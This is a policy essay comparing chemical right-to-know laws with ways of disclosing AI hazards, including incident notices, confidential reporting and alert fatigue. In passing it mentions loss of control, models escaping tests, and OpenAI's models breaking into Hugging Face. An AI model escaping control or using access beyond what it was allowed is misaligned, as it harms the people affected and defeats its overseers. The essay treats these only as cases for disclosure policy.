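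The chemical and AI cases are more alike in their incentives. In both, the owner knows most about the hazard while outsiders bear much of the harm. Kolt, a legal scholar, argues that AI developers have too little reason to install safeguards because they don't pay for harm spread across society. The same problem led neighbors of chemical plants to demand a right to know, and it exists whether or not the people at risk live near the hazard.

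### Which AI hazards are closest to a chemical leak

A notice about an AI incident that affects identifiable people most closely resembles a spill report under EPCRA. After the false tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic knew whom to tell, what had happened and when. The company can write such a notice without estimating future risk. The recipient can usually act on it too, for example by discarding the tip or changing a password.

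A software flaw that needs a patch is also similar to a chemical hazard, because a particular company can fix it, much as an operator can close a valve. Bommasani and colleagues recommend publishing general facts about a model's risks but giving details of a specific flaw first to those who can repair it. They add that several companies' models may share the same flaw, so telling only one developer may leave the others exposed.

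Deliberate misuse, such as an attack on a hospital planned with a model's help, is more like a worst-case scenario in a risk management plan. The developer can describe what might happen, but has little basis for estimating how likely it is.

Loss of control, in which a model acts harmfully and no human can direct or stop it, is least like the chemical case. There is no accident record at the scale people fear, no boundary to draw, and no instruction as simple as closing the windows. A notice could still report smaller events that might lead to it. Wei and Heim separate *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't, from events that did. A model that escapes from a test and damages nothing would be a near miss. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, would count loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Although a public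 count of such events wouldn't help households protect themselves, voters and researchers could follow it.

### One finding, three notices

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds it can disable a type of control software used by 400 water and electricity companies. The software's maker needs 60 days to produce a fix. The developer could disclose the finding in three ways, each based on one of the chemical laws.

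| | Yearly table of standard measures | Scenario with restricted detail | One-sentence general warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical model | Toxics Release Inventory | Risk management plan | Proposition 65 |
| Who receives it | Anyone, but mostly intermediaries | Software maker, officials and the 400 companies; the public gets a summary | Everyone |
| What they can do | Compare developers and press for change | Fix or disconnect the software; households can prepare | Almost nothing |
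| What an attacker gains | Proof that such an attack is possible | A great deal if the full version leaks, less from the summary | Almost nothing |
| What the developer has reason to change | Whatever the table measures | This model's safeguards and release date | Very little |

If the yearly table followed the inventory's calendar, a finding made in January would appear about 18 months later, in July of the following year, so the 400 companies would need a separate warning of the danger. The table would be more useful for showing whether a developer's models were becoming more dangerous, or whether its precautions were improving.

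A developer could also improve its figures by testing less. A plant releases the same toluene whether or not anyone measures it, but a dangerous ability that nobody tests for never appears in a table. Suppose the model disables the software in 30 percent of attempts. The chance that the developer sees no successes at all is:

With 2 attempts: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent

With 20 attempts: 0.7 multiplied by itself 20 times = less than 0.1 percent

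A developer that tried the attack only twice would have an almost even chance of reporting no successes. The table should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the successes, and ideally someone other than the developer would choose the test. Even an accurate success rate would not show how much harm the attack could do, just as pounds released don't show how toxic a chemical is.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake in rules on training data. Lawmakers often announce a goal, such as protecting privacy, and then require disclosures that are not enough to achieve it. Someone would first have to decide what the table should show, such as which developer's models could do the most damage to essential services.

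Leaving that choice to investors would probably exclude much of the harm to non-users. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in US securities filings. The filings covered the type of risk in 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Even the higher figure overstates the coverage, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies must tell investors about risks that could cost the company money, but many harms to outsiders never cost it anything.

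A fixed set of rows in each notice would make omissions easier to see. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, and recommended that companies report against a standard list. Most of those companies don't build frontier models, but a developer choosing its own categories could also leave out risks that are awkward to disclose.

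**The scenario.** This is the only one of the three notices that could help during the 60 days before the fix. The software's maker needs the full method in order to repair the flaw. The 400 companies don't, and sending it to them would be risky. If each had only a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − (0.999 multiplied by itself 400 times) = about 33 percent

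The companies could instead receive instructions on protecting themselves, such as disconnecting the software from the internet and having staff ready to run the pumps by hand. Officials could get enough detail to check that the companies had followed the instructions. Households could get a short notice advising them to store water and prepare for a power cut.

The developer should send these notices rather than wait for people to ask for them. The reading rooms for chemical accident scenarios had only 36 visits in three years, and a utility that doesn't know about a flaw can't request the file on it.

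Secrecy is in one respect easier to justify for software than for chemicals, because it can end sooner. A tank's worst-case distance may stay the same for decades, but the details of a software flaw become much less useful to an attacker once the utilities have installed the fix. The developer could then publish most of the scenario. But the fix would not remove the model's ability to find another flaw, so the public would also need to know what the developer had done about the model itself.

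A general warning might read, "Advanced AI models may be able to disrupt essential services." This is true and safe to publish, but residents could do as little with it as drivers can with a vague warning sign in a garage. In written testimony to the California Assembly, Polsky described the natural reaction to such a sign as "What should I do? Not park here?"

Proposition 65 warnings have changed products because a company can remove a listed chemical and then drop the label. Every frontier developer would have to give the AI warning, however careful it was, so none could drop it by becoming safer. The warning would have more effect if it applied only to models that failed a set test, and developers could drop it once their models passed. But regulators would then need an agreed threshold, which AI lacks.

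The scenario would be the best single design for this finding because it reaches the people who can stop the attack. A yearly table would still help outsiders notice when such findings become more frequent. The general warning would add little to the scenario or the table.

### When there are forty notices a year

Even useful notices can become useless if there are too many. Suppose developers send the public 40 notices a year, and only one calls for any action. The chance that a given notice matters is:

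1 ÷ 40 = 2.5 percent

A reader who ignores a notice will therefore be right 39 times out of 40. After a few months, many people would sensibly stop reading the notices and would probably miss the one that mattered.

Proposition 65 provides anecdotal evidence of this. Vivian Le, a lifelong Californian, described on the podcast 99% Invisible how common the warnings were. When she found one on the apartment building she was moving into, she didn't look up toluene, the chemical it named. Her story is consistent with the arithmetic, though one person's story can't show how common that reaction is.

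Whether 2.5 percent is too low depends on the reader. If each notice takes three minutes, reading all 40 takes two hours a year. That is very little time for a hospital's security officer, who might prevent a shutdown, but a poor use of time for most households. Researchers may also learn from the other 39 notices, because incidents that are harmless individually can show a pattern when viewed together.

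It would therefore make sense to put every notice in a public log and send households only the few that might require action. Suppose officials choose two of the 40 to send as alerts, and they have a 90 percent chance of including the important one. Suppose also that people read 20 percent of notices when they get 40 a year, and 90 percent when they get two. The chance that a person reads the important notice is then:

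All 40 sent: 20 percent

Two sent: 90 percent × 90 percent = 81 percent

These figures are invented, and the advantage would shrink if the officials were bad at choosing. If they had only a 20 percent chance of picking the right notice, their alerts would reach fewer people in time than sending everything would. Outsiders can use the log to check the officials' choices, but only afterward.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend a similar division for reports to government. They would at first require reports only of severe, narrowly defined events and leave reports of lesser ones voluntary, because broad or vague duties can swamp a system with poor data. But a narrow definition can miss a new kind of event, as California's did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A government could start with a narrow list and add to it when voluntary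 reports reveal something serious.

The absence of a notice can also mislead people. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, warns that if platforms label some AI-generated images and miss others, people may assume the unlabeled ones are real. Similarly, a household used to receiving alerts might take a month without one as proof of safety. Irfan would require platforms to test how many people can explain a label correctly and how many it falsely reassures. Developers could test a hazard notice this way before they needed to use it.

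### Public notice or officials only

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, ask whether a laboratory that found a dangerous new ability in its model would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly fix it. They propose a federal office to which companies could report voluntarily. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, set out a more detailed system in which government would receive the most information. Independent experts, and developers that contribute their own reports, would learn about risks and safeguards. The general public is not among the recipients.

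The best reason for this restriction is that details of a dangerous ability can help an attacker. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. The digital rights organization CDT (2025) notes that a developer may fear for its reputation if it admits that a model has hazardous abilities. A company that expects press coverage of every report may define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them.

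Public notices can also cause needless alarm. A vague announcement about water companies could lead people to buy up all the bottled water in the shops, although no attack had occurred. But saying too little can cause alarm too, as it did in the cryptography case. The essay on forever chemicals quotes Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, who held that public outrage grows when experts dismiss it.

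Another objection is that a warning can also serve as an advertisement. From an announcement that a model can disable a power company's software, customers and investors also learn how capable the model is, and rivals learn what to try next. CDT's concern about reputation seems to conflict with this objection, but both could be true, since a company might gladly announce an impressive ability and stay quiet about an embarrassing failure. The law could reduce this problem by specifying what a notice contains. For example, it could limit notices to what happened, who could be harmed and what they should do, with no comparison to other models.

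Mandatory notices may also become a formality. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) warns that disclosure could become a façade for developers that don't really invest in safety, and could crowd out more important information. The phosphoric acid case shows that publicity can direct effort to the wrong place, and the use of unlisted substitutes for BPA shows that companies can comply without making anyone safer. But secrecy doesn't prevent these problems, because a developer can game a confidential test as easily as a public one, and fewer people will be able to notice.

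Relying on officials alone works only if they have the skill, money and will to act. At Bhopal, local officials knew of safety problems but feared losing an employer. About a third of local emergency planning committees were inactive or of unknown status in 2021. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Officials can also act forcefully without explaining themselves. The policy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria." Those decisions may have protected people, but outsiders can't tell whether the blocked models were more dangerous than the ones the government allowed.

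One reason Bommasani and colleagues favor public disclosure in many cases is that citizens, journalists and researchers are often the first to identify harm from technology, especially when government resources are limited. The chemical record supports this, since much of the pressure on companies over their release figures came from campaigners and reporters.

The entitlement argument holds that people have a claim to the facts about dangers that others impose on them, whether or not disclosure brings such benefits. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds the same idea in calls for a "right to know" about AI decisions that affect a person, a right the European Union has partly put into law. A patient whose hospital could be shut down by an AI-assisted attack has at least as strong a claim as a job applicant rejected by an AI system.

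But this claim covers the danger and its likely consequences, not the method of attack. Residents near a chlorine tank are entitled to know how far the gas could travel, but they don't need instructions for opening the valve. The public and officials can receive different versions, which removes part of the need to choose between them. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government agency NTIA, takes this view, with some information going to government in confidence and some to affected people in a simple form.

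The two sides would still disagree about facts that help residents and attackers alike, such as which type of software has the flaw. A short delay in publishing them is reasonable while the software's maker prepares a fix. The AI developer should not decide alone how long the delay lasts, because it may also want to protect its reputation or a planned release. A law could set a limit of, say, 90 days and let an independent official extend it for stated reasons. Once the limit passes, the public notice should include the date the developer made the discovery, so outsiders can judge whether the wait was justified.
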